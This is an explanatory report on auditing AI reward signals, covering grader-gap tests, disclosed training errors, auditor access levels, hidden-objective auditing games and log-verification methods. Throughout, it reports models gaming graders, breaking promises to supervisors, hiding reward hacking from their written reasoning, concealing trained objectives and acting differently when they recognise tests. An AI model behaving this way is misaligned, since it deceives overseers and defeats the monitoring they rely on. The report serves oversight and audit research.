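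grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f and the leadership opposes it − rate of f when the grader opposes f and the leadership prefers it

The contrast is necessary because reading many documents about a coding style could make a model use it more often, no matter whose preference the documents describe. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because models can recognise that as a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

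In one experiment, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can't complete its task without that tool. The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
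|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 trials, so the 95% intervals are roughly 9 to 23 points for the early gap and 73 to 83 points for the late one. The growth is far too large to be due to chance. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour also tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed little.

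In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, Højmark and colleagues describe how they checked the measure. They trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap favoured whichever authority the model had been trained to please. They also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

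The results come from one training run, and the trend varied between evaluations. The released version of o3 also had safety training, so it may behave differently. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than it had before the fine-tuning, but a side effect that both copies share can't explain the gap between them.

The result shows how outsiders could go wrong by inferring rewards from behaviour. Copies of the same late checkpoint kept their promise 91% of the time after fine-tuning on one set of documents and 13% of the time after fine-tuning on the other. Someone who saw only the first copy might conclude that training had rewarded honesty. The test doesn't recover the reward signal, but it shows how much the model's good behaviour depends on what it has learned about grading. Højmark and colleagues recommend running such tests on checkpoints during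 training as well as after release. Outsiders would need the checkpoints and permission to fine-tune them, which only the developer can provide for a private model.

### Errors that developers have disclosed

Developers have sometimes publicly reported that a reward signal had unintended effects. Because the cause is known, these cases show what outsiders can find out.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company later blamed a combination of changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this signal had weakened the one that kept sycophancy in check.

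Users noticed the flattery within days. Some outsiders could have guessed the cause, since people are known to often like flattery. But new example answers, a different system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation) or a change in the weights of existing rewards could each have made the model more flattering. An outsider who could run both versions with the same system prompt could have ruled out the prompt, but not the other explanations.

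OpenAI's next disclosure, in 2026, concerned a symptom that outsiders hadn't seen. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers read this text to catch bad behaviour. If a grader also reads it and lowers the score when it looks bad, the model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. OpenAI found that it had mistakenly let some of its graders see this reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training samples.

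Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping training pressure off its models' reasoning, partly because the models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. That may have been a fair reading of the older models it cited, such as o3, but it was wrong about OpenAI's training as a whole. OpenAI discovered the error by building a system that detects grading of the models' reasoning and running it on past training runs, which no outsider could have done.

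OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had no substantial effect. The graders' scores didn't measurably change when they could see the reasoning, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, and its reviewer writes that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused.

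The remaining concern is rare events. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected samples, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. In a run of a million samples, the affected grader would score 15,000 and penalise 15. The average scores would barely move, but over a large enough run the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer thinks the error is unlikely, at perhaps 3%, to have led the models to hide something of this kind. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the training run, which is commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't work out how many such penalties there could have been.

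The review also considers how much its verdict depends on trusting OpenAI. The evidence looks very reasonable if every gap in the public information has a harmless explanation, but it won't convince a reader who suspects that the company chose what to share to reassure people. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing, so outside scrutiny improved the evidence even without direct access.

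In October 2026, Google reported a clearer effect in a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). During the run, the frequency of words related to reward hacking fell by 61%, while solution features associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

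Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The model would then have mentioned about 89 hacks in its reasoning at the start and 80 at the end, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would wrongly report that hacking had fallen by 10%.

An outsider who could read the reasoning and check every solution could have found the unmentioned hacks, but finding their cause would have been much harder. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that when training penalized models for moving away from the starting model, they also learned to hack while writing reasoning about solving the problem honestly. The reward formula relies on the same kind of penalty. The review of OpenAI's error lists training on earlier models' outputs and rewarding answers in a way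 that also changes how a model reasons as two more possible causes of misleading reasoning.

Google had better evidence because it could compare training runs. Mentions of hacking declined in one run but stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Outsiders couldn't have made this comparison because they had no outputs from the affected run, which was small and not part of any production model.

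## How much access each audit question needs

An auditor who wants to learn more about a private reward signal has to ask the developer for access, and the request should fit the question. A test for length bias needs only the reward scores for a few hundred pairs of answers, which even full access to the finished chatbot and its weights wouldn't provide. It is much harder to find out whether a developer's fixes have taught a model to hide a problem, and scores alone wouldn't show this, however many the auditor had.

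### Access to the chatbot and access to the reward signal

Most discussions of access use the terms that Casper, Kolt and colleagues set out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an auditor submits inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. With "de facto" white-box access, an auditor can run any analysis on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights.

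These terms describe access to one system, so an auditor has to say which one. In an audit of the chatbot, the reward model is part of the surrounding material. An auditor with white-box access to the chatbot can read all its weights but may still be unable to score an answer. Scoring answers takes only black-box access to the reward model, which is the same as scored-query access, and doesn't require using the chatbot.

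Two newer schemes combine kinds of access into levels. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3), which cover access to the model, information about it, and time. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. AL1 and AL2 give evaluators at least 20 business days, and AL3 gives them more. In practice, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

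Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on the company's statements. An AAL-2 audit takes months and rests mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. An AAL-3 audit lasts several years and gives auditors authority to examine any system or decision, and an AAL-4 audit is designed to detect deliberate deception. A very uncertain estimate puts the cost at $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately.

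Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes examining how a model was trained as well as the finished model. The proposal has three parts. In a checkpoint evaluation, the auditor tests versions of the model from different points in training. In a data inspection, the auditor examines the example answers, training tasks and reward models used in training, and the answers the model wrote during it. In a process review, the developer documents each change it made during the run and what prompted it.

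The table shows where each scheme places the same kinds of access.

| What the auditor can do | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | black-box | AL1 | AAL-1 | any checkpoint evaluation |
| Query checkpoints from training | not specified | AL1 | AAL-1 | checkpoint evaluation |
| Read token probabilities | grey-box | AL2 | AAL-1 | not specified |
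| Fine-tune on chosen data | white-box | AL2 | not specified | not specified |
| Read all activations and gradients | white-box | AL3 | AAL-3 | not specified |
| Examine training data | outside-the-box | AL3, as a detailed breakdown | AAL-2 in part, AAL-3 in full | data inspection |
| Read records of the developer's decisions | outside-the-box | not specified | AAL-2 | process review |

The access labels are inconsistent. Fine-tuning is white-box access in one scheme and grey-box in another, and AAL-1 is labelled black-box even though it includes the model's raw token scores. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could do as well as the access level.

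Neither Charnock and colleagues' tables nor Brundage and colleagues' list of access types mentions reward models. An auditor could reach AL3 without using the reward model to score any answers. An AAL-3 auditor's authority would extend to the reward signal, but at lower levels the auditor and the developer would have to agree to include it. A scored-query test is quick enough for an AAL-1 audit, but its conclusion would then depend on the company's unverified statement that it trained the chatbot with that reward model.

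### Limiting what the auditor sees

Apollo Research's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming model might reveal its goals partway through training but learn to hide them by the end, so testing only the finished model could miss them. Apollo Research is very uncertain whether this would happen. It also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. But its proposals for protecting trade secrets would also be useful in a simple audit of length bias.

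It distinguishes two kinds of secret. Diffuse secrets, such as training data, are valuable mainly in bulk, so the auditor can work on the developer's machines, with a limit on how much data leaves them. Concentrated secrets, such as an algorithmic trick, fit in a few sentences that an auditor can remember, so the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement.

By this test, a preference dataset is mostly a diffuse secret, while a grading rubric or a list of penalties is a concentrated one. A reward model falls in between, because a few hundred of its scores reveal little, but a very large number would help a competitor train a copy.

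Apollo Research suggests three ways to limit exposure during a data inspection:

1. Narrow slices. The auditor and developer find two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and the developer shares only the data from between them. This would have suited GPT-4o's flattery, which arrived with a single update. It would work badly for a bias that grew slowly over the whole run.

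2. Outdated runs. The auditor studies an older training run, whose secrets matter less. This is a good way to develop methods, but developers replace reward models often, so the findings may not apply to the current one.

3. Grading prompts that the developer runs. The auditor writes instructions for a language model that scans the training data, and the developer runs it and returns the scores. The auditor sees none of the data, so it is difficult to tell whether the instructions work. Apollo Research expects that improving them will almost certainly require some raw data, perhaps only the highest-scoring examples or those on which several grading models disagree most.

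A developer can similarly limit exposure during checkpoint evaluations by running a fixed set of tests that the auditor supplies. Letting the auditor query the checkpoints directly is more useful, because an odd answer often gives the auditor an idea for the next question.

### The 2025 auditing game

The case for deeper access is that black-box tests can find a fault but can't rule one out, since nobody can try every input. For example, Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier could tell from a chatbot's internal activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence against political sycophancy than any number of sample conversations.

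A 2025 contest seems to support them. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so, and four teams tried to discover its hidden objective. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only query the model through an API failed.

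This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only one team worked without the weights and data. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be that team. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) makes a similar point about its own contest, in which a single team looked for models that deliberately underperformed. The contest couldn't produce a detection rate, because a team can't repeat a blind test once it knows the answer.

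The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more. The training data for this model included invented documents that described the biases in plain language. With a real preference dataset, an auditor would have to infer from the labels that the reward model scores recipes higher when they include chocolate, because no document would describe that bias.

Having the tools doesn't guarantee success either. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in only 13% of attempts, and it tended to stick to its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

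Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it publicly. They first trained it on the same documents, which describe 52 biases. Next, they had it write several answers to each prompt, counted the biases each answer exploited, and trained it to prefer the answers that exploited the most. The model also exploited more of the five biases they had left out of this stage. They then trained it to resist questions about its objective.

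After that last stage, the model almost never admitted to exploiting reward models, even when the questioner already knew the secret. Indirect methods also failed, whether the model was writing the user's next message or continuing a description of an assistant that behaves strangely. These two methods had revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples in the original game, but the rates were close to zero in the replication.

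The replication therefore makes black-box access look even less useful, but these tests only checked whether the model's text mentioned reward models. The model still exploited the biases as much as before, and this was visible in its answers, one of which was published and includes the phrase "July has 31.0 days". An auditor looking for odd patterns in ordinary answers might well have noticed the unnecessary decimals, without learning why they were there.

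The researchers also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder. One feature was active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, and also when it read the documents describing the biases. This is a promising sign that the different habits share a mechanism. But the researchers already knew the biases when they picked this feature from the 20 most active ones, and it also responds to chemistry and other technical text. They ran no contest, and they say they don't know whether this analysis would have helped a team that didn't already know the biases.

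None of the methods in the replication tested the reward signal itself, which was a classifier that counted biases. An auditor with scored-query access could have submitted one recipe with chocolate and one without, and compared the scores. The auditor would still have needed to think of testing chocolate, but would not have had to extract the answer from a model trained to keep secrets.

### When more tools don't help

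*AuditBench* provides a larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which needed only black-box access. In that tool, a second language model wrote varied text openings, and the audited model continued them without the usual chat format. Tools that used the model's activations helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training in concealment, but lowered it by about four points on models with stronger training in concealment.

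Extra access can hurt an audit by taking up time and suggesting false leads, even though the auditor could in principle ignore it. When an auditing agent was given a tool that altered a model's activations to make the model more honest, the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they didn't have. The agent also left useful tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs where it could request plain text continuations but had to write the openings itself, it never requested any. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed, so a better agent might get more out of the same tools. The audited models had also been narrowly fine-tuned, which may make them easier to audit than a model whose bad behavior developed over a full training run.

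An ordinary chat window doesn't offer all the black-box tools in this test. Continuing raw text and choosing the first words of an answer both require special settings, so an auditor who asks for black-box access should specify both.

Black-box audits also depend on how openly a model reasons. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with planted biases in clinical reasoning. The more often a model explicitly used its bias in its written reasoning, the more often black-box audits found that bias (a correlation of 0.79). The pattern was similar with other tools, including those with access to the model's internals. A grader that penalises what a model writes in its reasoning may weaken the evidence that later audits rely on.

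The strongest recent argument for white-box access is that models can notice when they are being tested. The main example in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with Brundage's organisation AVERI, is an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the model's reasoning about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Ordinary black-box access doesn't allow this editing. A model can also recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic found signs of this in 6.5% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 0.8% in which the model said it recognised a test.

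This is a good argument for deeper access to chatbots, but it applies much less to ordinary reward models, because developers don't usually train them to behave well during tests. A model judge that reasons before it scores, however, is more likely to recognise a test. An auditor can reduce that risk by mixing matched pairs in with ordinary training prompts.

### Trading access for queries and computing

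Goyal and colleagues measured how far access, queries and computing power can replace one another. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network (a probe) to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it learned from, and its size. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's output. Higher levels added the model's raw score or token probabilities, then its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation), starting with the one nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times and drew contour lines through combinations that performed equally well. These lines show how much of one resource makes up for a shortage of another.

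The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, with gaps of different sizes. Increasing the queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest probes. Using a larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

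The fairness gap is defined by the classifier's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from those alone. The main difficulty is sampling error. Suppose a classifier says yes to half the people in each group. An auditor who compares two people from each group gets an estimate of the gap with a standard error of 0.5, which is too large to be useful. With 50 people from each group, the standard error falls to 0.1. Access to the hidden layers does little to make up for a small sample.

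In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the prediction flips but looks equally confident. The probe had to detect the switch. Its performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the final prediction, AUROC was about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. With this extra access, more queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

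The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and retains traces of it, so the auditor can see that the response came from a different input. But the developer in this experiment sent real activations from the wrong input. A developer who also forged the activations would be harder to catch.

The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, in conversations where a system prompt had told the model to deceive. The hidden layer nearest the output helped most, raising the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 transcripts and that one layer, the probes scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, they scored 0.90, so adding the layer helped slightly more than using 30 times as much data. With 3,000 transcripts and the layer, they scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times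 larger added at most 0.035.

The results behind these averages varied by model. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. On the Mistral model, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. An access rule based on tests of one company's model could therefore require too much or too little access to another company's model.

All of these scores came from the kind of lie the probes were trained on. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others. When a model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama and Mistral. More transcripts usually made the results on other kinds of lie slightly worse, and more access also made them worse for some kinds. The probes may partly have learned to recognise the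 instruction to lie, which isn't there when a model lies for other reasons.

None of the three tasks involved auditing a reward model, and two used tiny classifiers, so applying the results to reward signals is an inference. Testing for length or group bias is most like the fairness task because the scores define the bias, so testing more pairs should help more than examining the reward model's internals. Finding out whether a chatbot has learned to deceive its grader is closer to lie detection, where internals help but may only reveal familiar kinds of deception.

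Charnock and colleagues write that one aspect of access doesn't appear to substitute for another, since some hidden faults are very hard to find from outputs even with the full training data. That seems right for manipulated responses, where no number of queries helped, but wrong for the fairness gap. Goyal and colleagues sensibly conclude that an access rule should specify the number of queries and amount of computing along with the depth of access. For a reward model, "scored-query access for 1,000 pairs of the auditor's choosing" is a better requirement than "black-box access", which a developer could satisfy by scoring only ten pairs.

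### From the question to the access

The table lists the least access that seems sufficient to answer each of five audit questions. These minimums are judgments, even where researchers have tested the method, because no study has compared levels of access for any of the questions.

| Audit question | Least sufficient access | What stays unknown | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reward model favour longer answers? | Scored queries for several hundred matched pairs | How much this score counts in the total reward, and what training does with it | Method tested on public reward models |
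| Does it treat groups or dialects differently? | Scored queries, plus judgments of the same pairs by people from those groups | Whether the labels or the base model caused the gap | Method tested on public reward models |
| How reliable are the preference labels? | A random sample of records, with individual labels and the annotators' instructions | Whether a reward model trained on them learned the errors | Method partly tested on public datasets |
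| Does the reward signal include an undisclosed penalty? | Grading code, and logs of total and component scores | Penalties missing from the logs, or too rare to appear in the sample | Inference |
| Have repeated fixes hidden a problem? | A record of every fix and its trigger, plus checkpoints from before and after | Fixes nobody recorded, and how many fixes are too many | Inference |

For length bias, the developer could run the auditor's pairs and send back the scores, which for 400 pairs would be only 800 numbers. But the developer would then have the test and could adjust the reward model to pass it. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of adjustment in black-box audits generally, so the auditor should keep some pairs back for a later retest.

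An auditor can test for group bias without deeper access, but explaining the result would require the dataset, the base model, and probably permission to train a comparison model. This is because the same labels can produce different values in reward models built on Llama and on Gemma. Reviewing only the documents and data would be a poor substitute for testing the model's scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system. This reasoning applies equally to reward models.

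An auditor can check label quality from a small sample of records. If 16% of the labels are wrong and a reliable panel reviews 400 random records, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 3.6 points either way, which is precise enough for most purposes. In a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, 400 records are about a quarter of one percent of the total. The auditor has to draw the sample, since the developer could leave out the worst records. Checking whether annotators contradict themselves would also require repeated items and a code for each annotator, but not their names.

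### Finding a penalty that nobody mentioned

Querying the reward model for scores won't let an auditor detect a penalty that another component applies. An auditor who can query the total reward can detect the penalty with matched pairs, but only if they think to test for the behaviour that triggers it.

Training logs allow a more general check. The auditor adds up the disclosed components for each answer, using the developer's stated weights, and compares the sum with the total reward in the log:

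unexplained reward = logged total − sum of (weight × component score)

Suppose the reward model gives an answer 3 points, a correctness check adds 1, and a length penalty subtracts 0.5. The total should be 3.5. If the logged total is 1.5, something undisclosed has removed two points. The auditor can then read the answers with missing points and look for what they have in common.

The check works only if the log records the components separately and includes every score that affected training. Even then, it would have missed OpenAI's accidental grading of its models' reasoning if the log listed the grader under its usual name, because the scores would still have added up correctly. The mistake was that the grader could read the reasoning, so the auditor also needs code or records that show each grader's input.

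Auditors need very large samples to find rare penalties. If a penalty affects one answer in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. The grader in the earlier example scored 1.5% of the samples and penalised 0.1% of those, so it affected only 15 answers in a million, and an auditor would need about 200,000 records for the same chance. Few developers would hand over that many, so a more practical option is for the developer to scan the entire run with a program or grading prompt written by the auditor. OpenAI found its own error with an automated scan of past runs, which suggests this is feasible.

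### Repeated fixes during training

If a model starts exploiting a faulty grader during training, the developer can repair the grader and restart from a checkpoint saved before the problem began. It can also keep training the current model with added examples of better behaviour. Apollo Research accepts that each response may be reasonable, but worries that developers who keep changing the training until warning signs disappear may be selecting for models that don't show them.

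Suppose a developer responds to ten warning signs, and each response has a 10% chance of hiding the problem instead of removing it. If the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one problem is hidden. The final model and reward signal could both look fine, and even with the complete training data, an auditor might not be able to tell why the developer added a particular set of examples.

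A process review supplies that missing history. For each fix, the auditor would want to know what the developer saw, what it changed, and whether it checked the cause or only the symptom. The most worrying fixes would be those where staff saw something alarming in a model's reasoning and responded by training on nicer-looking reasoning. With checkpoints from before and after such a fix, the auditor could test whether the behaviour had stopped or had only disappeared from the model's reasoning.

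Sharing such a log reveals less than sharing the training data, and Apollo Research thinks developers could agree on a common format, with some redactions. Judging the log's contents is harder because nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is safe. For now, a process review can document the fixes and compare developers, but it can't determine whether a particular model has had too many fixes.

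## Checking that the reward signal shown is the one used in training

An auditor who thoroughly tests a private reward model may learn nothing about the chatbot if the developer trained the chatbot with something else. The developer might show a cleaner reward model, an outdated version, or one component of a mixture. To rule this out, the developer should commit to its files and logs before the auditor chooses what to examine. The auditor then rescores randomly chosen training records with the model shown, and checks the components, weights and versions against the training code and the record of changes.

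### Deliberate and accidental mismatches

Companies have interfered with outside checks before. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself and deleted the results.

A developer can mislead an audit by falsifying only a few answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that a company can hide a gap of one percentage point between two groups by changing two answers in an audit of 400 queries split evenly between them. In the earlier hypothetical test, where a reward model preferred the padded answer in 248 of 400 pairs, reversing 29 pairs would make the result statistically indistinguishable from 50%. If the auditor already knew the correct result for 20 of the pairs, and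 the developer didn't know which 20, the auditor would have about a 78% chance of catching that manipulation. False answers are hard to detect without such a reference. In the manipulation test by Goyal and colleagues, detection based on output labels alone did no better than chance.

Godinot and colleagues propose that the company answer many more queries than the auditor needs. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to retrieve some of the answers without revealing which ones, so the company has to falsify far more of them to be confident of passing. They worked out this scheme for simple yes-or-no classifiers. The scheme makes it harder to tamper with individual answers, but it wouldn't expose a company that answered every query honestly with a reward model it had never used in training.

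A mismatch can also be accidental. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the model's private reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases, preference models also received this reasoning. The error affected two earlier models as well, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Before Anthropic found it, an auditor who asked what the graders had access to would probably have received a sincere but wrong answer.

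### Committing before the auditor chooses

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it. The developer publishes the fingerprints of its reward models, rubrics, grading code and settings, and the auditor later checks that the files it receives match. The fingerprint of a large file reveals almost nothing about its contents. But someone could work out the contents of a very short file, such as a single penalty weight, by hashing guesses until one matched, so the developer should add random text to such a file before hashing it.

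For a log with millions of records, the developer can use a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. To show that a record belongs to the log, the developer supplies one hash from each level of the tree below the root. For 41 million records that is 26 hashes, so the auditor can check individual records without receiving the whole log.

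A matching fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed since the developer committed to it. A developer that waits until training is over could commit to a reward model it never used and a log it has rewritten. Developers should therefore publish fingerprints throughout the run. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for verifying how scientists train neural networks, proposes one root for each pass through the training data.

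### Rescoring a random sample

The auditor next draws random records from the log. Each should contain the exact input that every grader received, the component scores, the total reward and the version of each component. The auditor runs the committed reward model on the same input and compares the result with the logged score. If a share s of the records used a different reward and the auditor checks k of them:

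chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^k

For a share of 1%, 0.99^299 is just under 0.05, so 299 records give a 95% chance.

| Share of records with a different reward | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 8% | 36 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of records an auditor needs to sample is roughly three divided by the share of mismatches they want to rule out, however long the log is. If all 299 sampled records match, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the log used a different reward. In a log of 41 million records, up to about 400,000 could still be mismatches.

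Nguyen and colleagues tested the same formula on faked training runs by re-running ten random segments of each. When 10% of a run was fake, the formula predicted that at most 35% of such runs would go undetected, and 31% to 49% did, depending on the type of network. When 30% was fake, the formula predicted 3%, and 2% to 4% went undetected.

Redwood Research thinks that reading the exact grader input for 100 random samples would probably have caught Anthropic's error, which affected 8% of records. A random sample of that size has a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one affected record. The auditor has to read the input itself, because a score recomputed from the same faulty input would match the logged score.

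An earlier error at Anthropic affected less than 0.01% of samples, so 100 random records would have had at most a 1% chance of including one. The affected samples came mostly near the end of training, where Redwood Research suggests concentrating some of the checks. If 0.1% of a run's records used a different reward from the one shown, and all of them were in the final 1% of the run, then 29 random records from that final 1% would have the same 95% chance of including an affected record as 2,995 from the whole run.

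### When the sampling arithmetic fails

The 95% figure holds only if the log is complete, the sample is random and the scores can be reproduced.

Missing records are the hardest problem, because no sample of the log can include them. The auditor can at least compare the number of records in the log with the number the training code should have produced. If the code ran 10,000 steps, each with 512 prompts and eight answers per prompt, the log should contain 40.96 million records. If it has only 40 million, the developer has to explain the missing 960,000. The developer may have filtered out bad answers instead of giving them low scores, which Apollo Research lists among the details an inspector needs to know. Filtering also affects what the model learns, so the auditor should see the filter and a sample of the discarded answers.

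The sample isn't random if the developer picks it or can predict it. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows that a company can construct a sample that passes a fairness test and still resembles the full dataset closely enough to escape some statistical checks. Its main experiments used tables of data about people, but a developer could hand-pick training records in the same way. Drawing the records with a random number generated after the developer has committed to the log prevents this.

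Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the auditor reveals a fixed number of draws one stage at a time, the developer knows after the last draw that nobody will check the rest of the run. The developer should therefore learn which records the auditor has chosen only after committing to the whole log.

Honestly reported scores may not reproduce exactly, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on graphics processors. The auditor therefore has to allow some tolerance, but an auditor who allows too much misses real differences. In one of the faked runs that went undetected, the auditor had sampled a partly faked segment, but its error of 0.58 was within the allowed 0.65.

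Auditors can compare averages to detect changes too small to notice in a single record. Suppose rescoring normally produces errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the developer secretly subtracted 0.05 points from every long answer. No single record would look suspicious, but with 150 long answers and 149 short ones, the average discrepancies of the two groups would differ by more than four standard errors. Scores from model judges are harder to check because a judge may give the same answer a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. The auditor would need to repeat each judgment several times or have the developer log the random seed.

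### Reconciling the total with the code

A perfect match for one reward model doesn't show how much that model contributed to the total reward. The auditor has to add up the logged components, as in the search for undisclosed penalties, and confirm that the training code used the resulting total. The weights alone may not show each component's influence, because that also depends on how much its scores vary. If a reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of one point, and a rubric's scores vary independently with a standard deviation of two, the rubric accounts for 80% of the variance in the total even with equal weights.

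The auditor should match each record to the reward model version in use at the time, and each change of version or weight to an entry in the developer's change log. When reward models change every week, as Anthropic's did late in the HH-RLHF work, rescoring every record with the last version would produce many mismatches that aren't evidence of misreporting.

That record should also explain any point where the developer went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained again. Otherwise, the developer could present the log of one branch and release a model from another. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking that the hash at the end of each segment matches the hash at the start of the next, and that the last hash matches that of the final model.

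To find out whether a grader used information it shouldn't have seen, Redwood Research suggests changing only the model's reasoning in random records and checking whether the reward changes. A developer could automate this across many records, and an auditor could supply the changes.

### Tying the log to the trained model

A determined developer could defeat all these checks by training with one reward signal and keeping a second, fabricated log with scores from a clean signal. Every record in that log would match when auditors rescored it. Looking for implausible statistics wouldn't reliably expose the fake. When Nguyen and colleagues filled the faked part of a run with slightly altered statistics from its genuine part, none of their statistical detectors did much better than guessing.

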